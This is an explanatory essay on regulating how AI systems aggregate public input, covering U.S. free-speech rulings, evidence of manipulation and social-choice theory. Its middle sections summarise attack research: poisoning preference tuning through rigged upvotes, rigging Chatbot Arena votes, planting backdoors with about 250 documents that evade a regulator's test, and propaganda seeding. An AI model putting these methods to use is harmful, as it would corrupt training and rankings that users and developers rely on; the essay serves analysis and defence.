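*Moody* leaves room for other kinds of regulation. Under the intermediate scrutiny test, a law that burdens expression must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing free expression. In the 1990s the Court used this test to uphold a rule requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. The government wanted to preserve those stations for households without cable, not to change the mix of opinions on television. Kagan wrote that when a law's aim is not to alter speech, the prospects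 of permissible regulation are "entirely different".

A law to stop fake accounts looks more like the cable rule than the Texas law, because one person posing as a thousand deceives people whatever opinion the accounts express. But a law meant to make chatbots "reflect the public fairly" would look much more like the Texas law.

The Court expressly declined to rule on feeds whose algorithms respond solely to what users do online, without applying any standards of the platform's own. It also said the state laws might cover customer reviews on the marketplace Etsy, a simple form of public input, and left the lower courts to decide whether displaying them involves editorial judgment. Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that if people decide to remove certain posts and write an algorithm to do it, the First Amendment protects their decision. But if the owners ask an AI tool to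 remove whatever is "hateful" and the tool determines what counts, she wondered whether any human being has made an expressive choice. Goldman (2024) called the majority opinion a "rousing celebration" of free speech online but thought a final resolution of the two cases was probably years away.

### Whether later rulings reach AI training

The most useful tests since then have come from California, where a law passed in 2024 bars platforms from showing children personalised feeds without a parent's consent. NetChoice challenged the law, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on the challenge in 2025. The court described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences back to them. It let the provisions on personalised feeds stand because NetChoice had not shown that their unconstitutional applications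 substantially outweighed the constitutional ones.

Meta, TikTok and Google then sued individually. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), found that they had not shown their feeds to be expressive. The companies said that their feeds conveyed roughly the message "we think you will find this interesting". The judge answered that the companies left that decision to software that predicts what will keep each user engaged, and that the feed was merely "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies also argued that their employees had chosen the algorithms' goals, such as maximising engagement, but this did not persuade him. The ruling is preliminary, and a full trial could produce a different result.

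By this reasoning, a system trained only on clicks or thumbs-up ratings would have a weak claim to protection. Most chatbots are harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic have written principles for how their models should behave, and these resemble the community standards that mattered in *Moody*. In April 2025, ChatGPT learned from both users' ratings and other signals, which would place it near the middle of the Ninth Circuit's spectrum.

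The more a developer adds its own standards to a system, the stronger the free-speech objection to a mandate becomes and the less the system resembles an election. A mandate limited to systems that mostly reflect what their users want would therefore be easier to justify on both grounds, but it would leave out much of what shapes a modern chatbot.

The ruling closest to AI training comes from xAI's lawsuit against California's Assembly Bill 2013. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on twelve topics, including its sources and whether they cleaned or modified it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between AI models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate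 First Amendment* (2026). He applied a form of intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of success but had not shown that it was likely to win.

Bernal also rejected xAI's complaint about state influence. He found nothing in the law to suggest that California was trying to influence what the models produce, and no sign that it planned to regulate or censor them based on their data. This reasoning would not defend a mandate on aggregation, because the purpose of such a mandate is to change how data affects a model's behaviour.

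xAI appealed, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28. Simpson thinks the case could still weaken transparency laws across the country. xAI has also challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images, but AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the dispute is about what a model produces. None of these rulings decides whether choosing and weighing training data is itself a form of expression.

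### How the objection bears on each kind of law

The free-speech objection is strongest against a design mandate, because such a law replaces the developer's way of combining input with the state's. Much would depend on the legislature's reasons. Two states might pass the same law requiring chatbots to use the median rating, one after collecting evidence of fake accounts and the other after the bill's sponsor complained that chatbots are too left-wing. The second law would probably fail, since the Supreme Court quoted very similar remarks by Texas politicians in explaining what was wrong with their law. A law requiring something like the group-aware consensus measure from Anthropic's consultation, which favours statements with support in every opinion group, would also be vulnerable, because its aim would be hard to describe as anything except a better balance of views.

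Even a state with good reasons would have to explain why developers must use the median when identity checks might stop the same fraud. The objection is weaker against a rule for star ratings on a shopping site, where the site's only message, if any, is that customers gave a product 4.2 stars.

A performance standard avoids part of this problem because developers choose the method, but the test itself creates a danger. A regulator that picks questions about immigration and vaccines, and decides which answers count as distorted, has some influence over what models say on those subjects. It would have less influence if it drew the questions at random and measured only how far the answers moved, regardless of direction.

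Whether the standard survives in court also depends on what it covers. A rule that no small group may change more than 1 percent of a model's answers would limit honest groups along with fraudulent ones. In *Moody* the Court repeated its older view that government may not restrict some people's speech to "enhance the relative voice of others", and a general cap on influence comes uncomfortably close to doing that. The regulator could avoid the problem by testing only for deception. For example, one tester could pose as a thousand users to check whether the model treats them as a thousand people. Such a standard seems to have a reasonable chance of being upheld.

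A process duty is the easiest to defend, at least if it requires only assessment and reporting. Bernal's ruling supports this, though the appeal could overturn it. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, about the brief it filed in the appeal, argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The amount of detail required would matter, because a lower court in the Florida case thought that making platforms explain millions of decisions a day was too heavy a burden, and the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether such duties unduly burden expression. Summarising once a year how it filters its data is a much lighter burden for a developer than explaining every page it discards.

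Bernal's ruling also suggests a partial answer to the complaint about vagueness. xAI had argued that nobody could know what a "high-level summary" was, and he replied that the law lists precisely what to include. A legislature could likewise list what a risk assessment must cover, such as fake accounts, disguised websites and the weight given to users' ratings.

The duty to "take reasonable measures" could let a regulator keep rejecting a company's measures until its chatbot says something different about a war. The state would then have the influence that critics fear, and that influence would be less visible than under a design mandate. Enarsson discusses a proposal that would reduce this risk by allowing the Commission to require only content-neutral measures where speech is lawful. Under that limit, a regulator could tell a developer to look for networks of disguised websites but could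 not tell it to give less weight to pro-Russian opinions.

### Where the positions disagree

Apart from the constitutional question, which American courts have yet to settle, the case for a mandate and the cases against it depend on different answers to these questions:

- How often does fabricated input change what a widely used AI system says or recommends? If developers' own filters already stop most of it, there is little for a mandate to do.
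- Can any aggregation rule guarantee a limit on manipulators' influence without ignoring sincere minorities or making the system much less accurate?
- Do systems designed to resist manipulation actually do so once real people use them, and what do they lose in participation or quality?
- Can a provider tell whether accounts belong to different people without ending anonymity, and can a law separate deceptive coordination from ordinary organising?
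- Does election law protect the count mainly by prescribing how officials must count, by securing the process, or by punishing fraud?
- Do the EU's existing duties already require providers to protect public input, or are they too vague to require anything in particular?
- Could a regulator tell whether a provider had complied, and would that be easier than catching the manipulators?

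## How much manipulation has been shown

In experiments, researchers have taught models falsehoods through users' ratings, moved chatbots up a leaderboard with rigged votes, and planted hidden behaviour with a few hundred documents. Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence concerns chatbots finding propaganda when they search the web, which doesn't change the trained model. Microsoft's chatbot Tay may still be the clearest case of outsiders changing what a publicly available AI system learned.

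### Users' ratings

ChatGPT's users can rate its answers but can't write them, which ought to limit what a malicious user can teach it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested a way round this in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker asks a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the answer if it is false. In one test, the false statement was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle.

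The team used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, small by commercial standards. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the simulated attacker and 1,800 from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. Before this training, the model picked the false statement in 5 percent of two-option questions about the invented things. Afterwards it did so in 51 percent, or 65 percent if the attacker's prompts had included the question itself. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the manipulation.

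False financial news, such as a 9 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index, gave a similar result. The model chose the false headline 34 percent of the time before the attack and about 81 percent after it. With only 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the figure was still 73 percent. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings do little to cancel the attack because they pull the model in unrelated directions. Similarly, one voter can decide the race for a minor office on a long ballot if everyone else leaves that line blank.

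The attack worked much less well when the researchers asked open questions, which is how most people use a chatbot. When asked what a wag is, the model gave its original answer, even after the attacker had supplied 2,000 of 5,000 ratings. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the model gave false answers 16 percent of the time. But in computer code, after only 200 malicious ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60 percent of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already does sometimes than to make it assert a new fact.

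The results also depended on the training method. Most of them come from KTO, a form of preference tuning that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. When the team switched to DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the planted claim in 11 percent of two-option questions and repeated it in 5 percent of open answers. The team describes the two methods' results as comparable, but 11 percent is far below the 65 percent found with KTO.

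The researchers assembled the attacker's ratings themselves, whereas a user of a commercial system would have to submit hundreds of very similar prompts without triggering a filter. OpenAI also combined users' ratings with other reward signals, some of which would probably penalize a false answer. GPT-5, a commercial model, did follow the random-choice prompt and produced the planted statement 43 percent of the time, but the researchers couldn't train it on the results. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in common training methods, but not whether one user could exploit it in ChatGPT.

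### Public votes

The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote, and a high rank is valuable publicity. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use to fit reward models.

Someone who wants to promote one model could wait for it to appear and always vote for it, but this is slow because Chatbot Arena had more than 190 models and any one of them appeared in only about 1 percent of contests. Earlier research estimated that moving a model up a single place would take over 10,000 votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a method that needs fewer votes because it uses every contest. The ranking formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can still help.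 If the favoured model has often beaten model A, a vote for A against model B raises A's score, which makes those earlier wins count for more.

Min and colleagues tested vote rigging on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, rather than on the live site. In an idealised version, where the attacker knew which models had written the answers, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model about 10 places, compared with 4 for the simpler method. The idealised attack therefore needed roughly 2,000 votes per place. They also state that "hundreds" of votes can improve a model's rank, which is plausible where two models have nearly equal scores, but at that average rate hundreds of votes wouldn't raise a model ten places.

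A real attacker would have to guess which model wrote each answer. The team trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing, and it identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers collected from the real platform, depending on the model and the prompts. In a smaller and more realistic simulation with 25 models, an attacker with access to past votes gained five places on average, while one who could see only the public scores gained three.

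The defences helped, but none of them was enough:

- Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80 percent of the gain from the simplest strategy. An attacker can avoid this by varying the votes.
- A statistical test could pick out accounts that voted unlike normal users. But when the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the test's detection accuracy fell to 20 percent, and the attacker lost less than 15 percent of the gain.
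- Discarding votes for the expected loser still left the attacker with six or seven places at the strictest setting. This filter would also throw out honest visitors who preferred the underdog's answer.

Min and colleagues told the site's operators about the problem in September 2024. Their simulations don't show that anyone has rigged the real leaderboard. The results also concern rankings rather than training, though a developer who fits a reward model to public votes uses similar mathematics. In both cases, a person's influence depends on how many votes they can cast. A limit on votes per person would make 20,000 votes very hard to cast, if the site could tell people apart.

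### Planted documents

Text planted on the web is harder to limit in this way because web pages aren't tied to individual voters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted documents made up around 0.00016 percent of the training text.

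The result, which the World Economic Forum describes as a "hidden vulnerability", was a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In the main experiment, the trigger was a rare phrase that made the model produce gibberish. This is a nuisance, and most users would never see it.

The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted the planted documents. An article about Ukraine would be one among millions, so the result doesn't show that 250 articles could change what a chatbot says about the war. Hillel and colleagues saw a similar difference when their model adopted insecure code but mostly did not adopt invented facts.

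The finding still suggests that some kinds of mandate would do little to stop backdoors. A backdoored model could easily meet the sample performance standard, which limits changes in a model's answers on a regulator's test, because the regulator's questions wouldn't contain the trigger. Removing duplicates wouldn't help much either if the attacker wrote 250 different documents.

### The claim that Russia is grooming chatbots

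The most publicised allegation of real-world manipulation concerns the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites that mostly repackage material from Russian media and pro-government blogs in many languages. Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024, according to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the sites published about three million articles a year and attracted almost no real readers. The group concluded that the articles were meant mainly for AI systems, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. Writing for AI systems in this way became known as "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

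The sites' lack of readers suggests that machines were the target but doesn't prove it, since a contractor paid per article might produce the same sites. Another Russian operation provides better evidence of intent. In June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that the documents describe fake think tanks, media outlets and reference sites built to shape what search engines and AI systems treat as true. This suggests that at least some propagandists are trying to manipulate AI systems, but not that they succeed. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) raised the question of whether the alarm had become a moral panic.

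The largest test so far suggests that covert sites have had little success. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian.

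Those are large differences, but the Pravda network supplied only 1 percent of the hostile citations. Most of the rest came from Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The rate also didn't rise before the election, as it might have if somebody had organised a campaign to influence the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources. In their comparison test on the 2026 Swedish election, 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers cited hostile sources, so the problem isn't limited to Latvia. They think Latvia's Russian-language media, which Moscow has long tried to influence, made it worse there.

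The answers were generally factual, which matters when interpreting the 34.6 percent. An assistant can, for example, cite a Russian state news agency for the date of an election and get the date right. But readers were rarely told that the source belonged to a state, and those who follow the link may also see much of the agency's other material.

### Data voids

"Data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing, are a competing explanation for chatbots' use of propaganda. A search tool that finds only propaganda on a subject will return it, whether or not anyone wrote that propaganda for machines. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) concluded from a small audit that data voids, not manipulation, explained chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites.

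A BBC reporter showed how easily one person can shape chatbots' answers on a topic with little other information. He spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google's AI tools and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Claude did not. The chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching the web, since developers don't retrain and release chatbots overnight in response to a new page. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) nevertheless presents the stunt as an attack on training data.

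The hot-dog ranking also shows that a data void and manipulation can occur together. Nobody else had written about the subject because the reporter made it up. A propagandist can create the same kind of void by inventing a battle, since reputable newspapers don't usually report that a battle didn't happen.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which monitors disinformation, built its audit around such cases. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russian state media reported its capture in July 2026, but GDI says Russia did not capture it. When asked about the village, the model Mistral Large answered that Russia had taken it, citing the Russian Ministry of Defence. When the researchers asked the question eight times, the answers ranged from repeating the claim as fact to reporting that there was no evidence for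 it. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russian state media and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

Voids don't explain every case. In the Latvian study, hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where better sources were presumably available but the assistants still used state media, at least in Russian. Filling gaps with good journalism would help with Volnoye, but changing how the assistants rank sources would do more for the problem in the Latvian study.

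### Why the rates differ so much

Other audits have found rates between about 17 and 71 percent. In a June 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chatbots repeated false Russian claims in 31.75 percent of answers, a figure cited in *AI and Data Voids* by NewsGuard researcher Sadeghi (2025). NewsGuard's better-known audit of March 2025 tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network and found a rate of 33 percent. The press took this as evidence that Russia was grooming the models, as in Gizmodo's *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*.

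Demos, a British think tank, tested how five AI models respond to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation poses as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. As Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies into meat products, and turned them into questions in English, French and German. The models endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6 percent of about 3,000 answers. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without warning readers about the source, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

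The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots questions in five western European languages about the war in Ukraine. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and questions biased towards Russia led to more such citations.

| Audit | Questions about | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
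| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | An election | Citing a hostile-state source, even for a true statement | 4.0% to 34.6%, by language |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Known false claims | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
| Demos | False claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |

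Much of the spread in the rates comes from the choice of questions. GDI looked for subjects that mainstream outlets had ignored, so its rate ought to be high. A chatbot asked about an election can find many more reliable pages. Language matters too. The Latvian study found the most hostile sources in Russian, and ISD asked no questions in that language.

The audits also count different things. GDI counts Claude's careful answer about Volnoye toward its 70 percent because the answer repeats the claim, although a good newspaper might have written something similar. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true 28 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for Mistral. Multiplying these figures by the repetition rates gives about 20 percent of all Claude's answers and 34 percent of Mistral's. On that stricter measure, GDI's results are much closer to those of NewsGuard and Demos.

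The choice of models also matters. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral said that its consumer product has safeguards that the raw model lacks. Flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* complains that Demos mainly proved that chatbots sometimes accept the premise of leading questions about made-up stories. That seems a fair criticism of the 16.6 percent figure, which is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet such claims. None of the five audits can show how often that happens, because they all chose their subjects.

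Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots directly for articles from RT and Sputnik, two outlets banned in the EU, and most of them complied, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This tested whether chatbots respect sanctions, but it isn't evidence of manipulation, because users who ask for RT's headlines are getting what they requested.

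### What a rule on training could have prevented

A rule on training would have stopped very little of the propaganda in these audits. The claim about Volnoye dated from July 2026, and the models answered questions about it in August using web searches. In *AI Manipulation* (2026), Miller, who led the Demos research, distinguishes the manipulation his team found, which he says works "without touching the model at all", from attacks on training data.

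Some of the manipulation does resemble ballot stuffing, though. The chatbots in the Demos study cited the foundation's material through 437 different links to a group of sites that made one source look like many. A search tool that recognised the common source could count it once. To require this, the law would have to cover retrieval, which in the EU raises the separate question of ChatGPT's legal status.

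Even a good rule against disguised sources would have changed little in Latvia, where most of the hostile citations led to outlets that don't hide their connection to the Russian state. Requiring chatbots to label state media would have been more useful. Blocking sites has had mixed results. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number that agreed with the false claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few answers to show an effect in either direction. Perhaps other sites had already copied the claims.

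Rules on training fit the laboratory attacks better. If a developer accepted at most ten ratings from each user, the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* would need 20 accounts to supply 200 ratings. That is still easy without identity checks, but a filter could look for coordinated accounts. A developer could counter planted documents by checking where its text comes from or searching it for suspicious patterns. Neither method resembles taking a median, and a law that prescribed one technique for both attacks would be unsuited to at least one of them.

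The audits don't show whether propaganda has also changed the trained models. GDI, Demos and the NATO centre all tested systems that could search the web, so their results can't separate what a model had learned from what it had just looked up. A better test would put the same questions to models with search switched off, and ideally compare a model trained on the Pravda network's articles with one trained without them. If the network's three million articles a year average 500 words, they come to roughly 2 billion tokens, which is about 0.04 percent of the web text in Olmo 3's training mix, before any filter removes copies. A share that small is unlikely to change a model's opinions broadly, but the experiment with 250 documents is a reason not to rule out narrower effects, especially on subjects that few other people write about.

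## What an aggregation rule can and cannot guarantee

No aggregation rule can resist every kind of manipulation. Some rules remove the incentive to lie and others limit how far one account can move the result, but each guarantee holds only under certain conditions and sacrifices some accuracy or responsiveness. If an attacker can open unlimited accounts, the only safe rules ignore how many people hold each view. A law that simply required training to be "manipulation-resistant" would therefore be impossible to satisfy. A legislator has to choose which manipulation to stop and how much accuracy or responsiveness to give up.

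### Why people can gain by lying

A developer might ask 100 people what its chatbot should do when a user asks whom to vote for. The chatbot could refuse to answer, describe the candidates or recommend one.

- 45 people prefer refusing, then describing, then recommending.
- 30 people prefer describing, then refusing, then recommending.
- 25 people prefer recommending, then describing, then refusing.

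If the option with the most first choices wins, the chatbot refuses. But the 25 people who like refusing least can get a result they prefer by pretending that describing is their first choice, since describing then wins 55 to 45.

The developer might try to fix this by holding a run-off between the top two options. If everyone votes honestly, recommending drops out and describing beats refusing by 55 to 45, so those 25 people no longer need to lie. But the people who prefer refusing can now gain by lying. If six of them vote for recommending in the first round, the count is 39 for refusing, 31 for recommending and 30 for describing. Describing drops out, and refusing wins the run-off by 75 to 25.

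In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the rule again would not solve the problem. If a strategyproof rule accepts every possible ranking, can produce at least three outcomes and never leaves the result to chance, it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always chooses one particular participant's favourite, whatever everyone else wants.

The theorem shows that somebody could gain by lying in some situation, but not that lying is easy. The six people in the example needed to know roughly how everyone else would vote. If sixteen had tried the same trick, refusing would have been eliminated in the first round. Some rules are also harder to manipulate than others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that choose an option whenever it beats every other option head to head, as describing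 does here.

With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Rules that use chance can be strategyproof too. In a random dictatorship, the organiser picks one participant at random and follows that person's wishes, so nobody has a reason to misstate their own.

### When the median works

The three options in the example run from most to least cautious. Everyone has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. Hao and Duan (2026) note in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that even groups can't gain by lying together.

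If the 100 people line up by their favourite options, the two in the middle both want the chatbot to describe the candidates, so that is the median. Someone who wants it to refuse is already on the cautious side of the median. Claiming a more extreme view would not change the median, and claiming a less cautious one could only move it further from refusal.

This doesn't work for people whose preferences have two peaks, such as someone who wants the chatbot either to refuse or to give a frank recommendation and finds neutral descriptions useless. It also becomes harder when people decide several things at once. A developer can take the median of each separately (the coordinatewise median). If everyone wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal point, this is essentially the only strategyproof rule for two-dimensional choices that treats participants alike and never jumps suddenly,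 according to Farhadkhani and colleagues.

The coordinatewise median can give strange results. Suppose three people each have 100 points to divide among accuracy, kindness and brevity, and each gives all 100 to a different quality. Every quality receives one score of 100 and two of 0, so all three medians are 0, even though each person's scores add up to 100.

### When the average is safer

The median's best-known advantage is that extreme answers have little effect on it. If 1,000 people answer 10 and one person answers 1,000,000, the average is about 1,009, while the median is still 10. A developer could also limit the damage by capping the scale. With a maximum of 100, the same person could raise the average only to about 10.09.

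When a population is divided, the median can be easier to manipulate than the average. Suppose 1,000 people rate, from 0 to 1, how freely a chatbot should discuss a disputed subject, and 501 answer 0.2 while 499 answer 0.8. The median is 0.2 and the average is 0.4994. An attacker then adds three fake accounts that answer 0.8. There are now 502 answers of 0.8 and 501 of 0.2, so the median jumps to 0.8, while the average rises only to 0.5003.

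Which rule is safer therefore depends on how the population's answers are distributed. If the 1,000 honest answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, three fake accounts at 1 would raise both the median and the average by about 0.0015. A mandate to use the median everywhere would make closely divided questions the easiest to manipulate. A close election has the same weakness, but it has to pick a winner, while a developer can often settle on 0.5.

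### Two measures of resistance

Statisticians often describe a rule's resistance to manipulation by its breakdown point, the share of bad inputs above which an attacker can move the result without limit. The average has a breakdown point of zero, because on an unlimited scale a single absurd answer can move it any distance. The median has a breakdown point of 50 percent, because it stays within the range of the honest answers as long as fewer than half of all answers are bad.

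That range may be wide, however. In the divided population, 0.3 percent of the answers moved the median from one camp to the other. Breakdown points are also of little use for ratings from 1 to 10, because even the average can't go beyond 10. A statute that specified only a breakdown point could therefore allow the manipulation it was meant to prevent.

A resilience bound limits how far each person can move the result. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) calls a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one person's input changes each score by at most L, so F malicious people can move a score by at most F × L. Neither the average nor the median has such a bound. If only one person has rated a video, that rating is both the average and the median. On a large platform, many items have few honest ratings or none.

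Allouah and colleagues' solution is a regularised median. If x₁ to xₙ are people's scores, the rule chooses the result z that makes this sum as small as possible:

z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + … + |z − xₙ|

Without the first term, this is the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result, z, towards zero with a force of z/L, which grows with distance. Each person pulls z towards their own score with a force of one, as under the ordinary median. Unless z lands exactly on somebody's score, it settles where z/L equals the number of scores above it minus the number below. One extra person can therefore move it by at most L.

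If L is 0.1, the divided population gives a result of 0.2, and three fake accounts leave it there. Five move it to 0.3, since there are then three more accounts above the result than below it, and ten move it to 0.8. A developer could make an attack harder by setting L at 0.001, and the attacker would then need 802 accounts to reach 0.8.

This protection also makes the rule less responsive to honest people. With L at 0.001, an item that ten honest people all score 0.8 gets only 0.01. Even with L at 0.1, the rule favours whichever side is closer to zero. If 501 people wanted 0.8 and 499 wanted 0.2, the result would be 0.2, because a result of 0.8 requires a margin of at least eight people. Whoever decides what zero means therefore sets a default that narrow majorities cannot overturn. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system that uses a version of this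 rule and reports the same trade-off in simulations, where looser bounds gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy.

### Strategyproof training

People who help train a chatbot compare answers instead of submitting numbers, and they care about how the finished model behaves. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted the definition of strategyproofness to this setting. A training method is strategyproof if, whatever data the other raters supply, no rater can expect to benefit more from the trained model by misrepresenting their preferences than by answering truthfully. The method is ε-strategyproof if lying can raise a rater's expected benefit by at most ε.

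Their proof that a recent method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, fails this test needs only two raters and two answers. In everyday terms, one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A has half a point of each quality, while answer B has three-quarters of a point of detail and no warmth. The method is designed to find the highest total benefit, so if both raters are honest, the model learns to give A, which is worth 1 point in total compared with 0.75 for B.

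The first rater can do better by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A then appears worth nothing to that rater and half a point to the other, and B wins with a total of 0.75. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to zero. Much the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to help whichever rater is worst off.

Ordinary RLHF, which pools everybody's comparisons, is harder to classify. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes it as open to strategic answers because the pooling works like a Borda count. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that pooled RLHF approaches strategyproofness as raters become more consistent. In the paper's model, if 70 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the chatbot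 gives A about 70 percent of the time, so a rater who votes falsely would only make it give their less preferred answer more often.

The two results probably differ because they assume different uses of the scores. A developer who trains a chatbot to give the top-scoring answer almost every time turns the vote back into a contest with one winner, where the Borda lie benefits the voter who tells it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that aggressive training can turn even a small gap in scores into a large change in what the model says. A regulator who examined only how a company combined its ratings could miss this effect.

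### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case deliver at most 1/k of the benefit that the best model would provide. For 100 raters, that is at most 1 percent.

In a bad case for dictatorship, each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 point to that rater, and all of them share a second choice worth almost 1 point to each. Every other answer is worth almost nothing to them. A model that gives the shared second choice provides nearly 100 points in total, while a dictatorship, which gives one rater's favourite, provides about 1.

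The proof shows that a strategyproof training method that did better than this could also serve as a voting rule of a kind that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved impossible. Using chance doesn't help, because Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule with random elements must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options. Neither is likely to find the compromise that everyone would accept.

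Real disagreements may be much milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save in an accident). The rule lost only a limited share of the achievable benefit in all four datasets. They also showed that a developer need not draw lots, because a single model that varies its answers can usually produce the same average results.

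If a person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features of the answers, developers have strategyproof options besides random dictatorship, such as putting every choice between two answers to a separate vote. Even under that assumption, random dictatorship can in theory lose nearly all the benefit when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. In the more moderate case of the chatbot that advises students about the Pell Grant, random dictatorship would mention the grant one time in five, because a fifth of the users want it to, and would therefore provide only a fifth of the benefit of always mentioning it.

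### A median for trained models

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, as a list of weights on features such as detail and warmth, with a margin of error around each estimate. It then takes the median weight for each feature and calculates how each possible model would perform under the least favourable weights within those margins. The developer chooses the model that does best on this cautious estimate.

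If the method had everybody's exact weights, it would be strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them, a rater may gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore roughly halves the possible gain. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of behaviour a liar might try to produce, because good data about sensible answers is little help in judging extreme ones.

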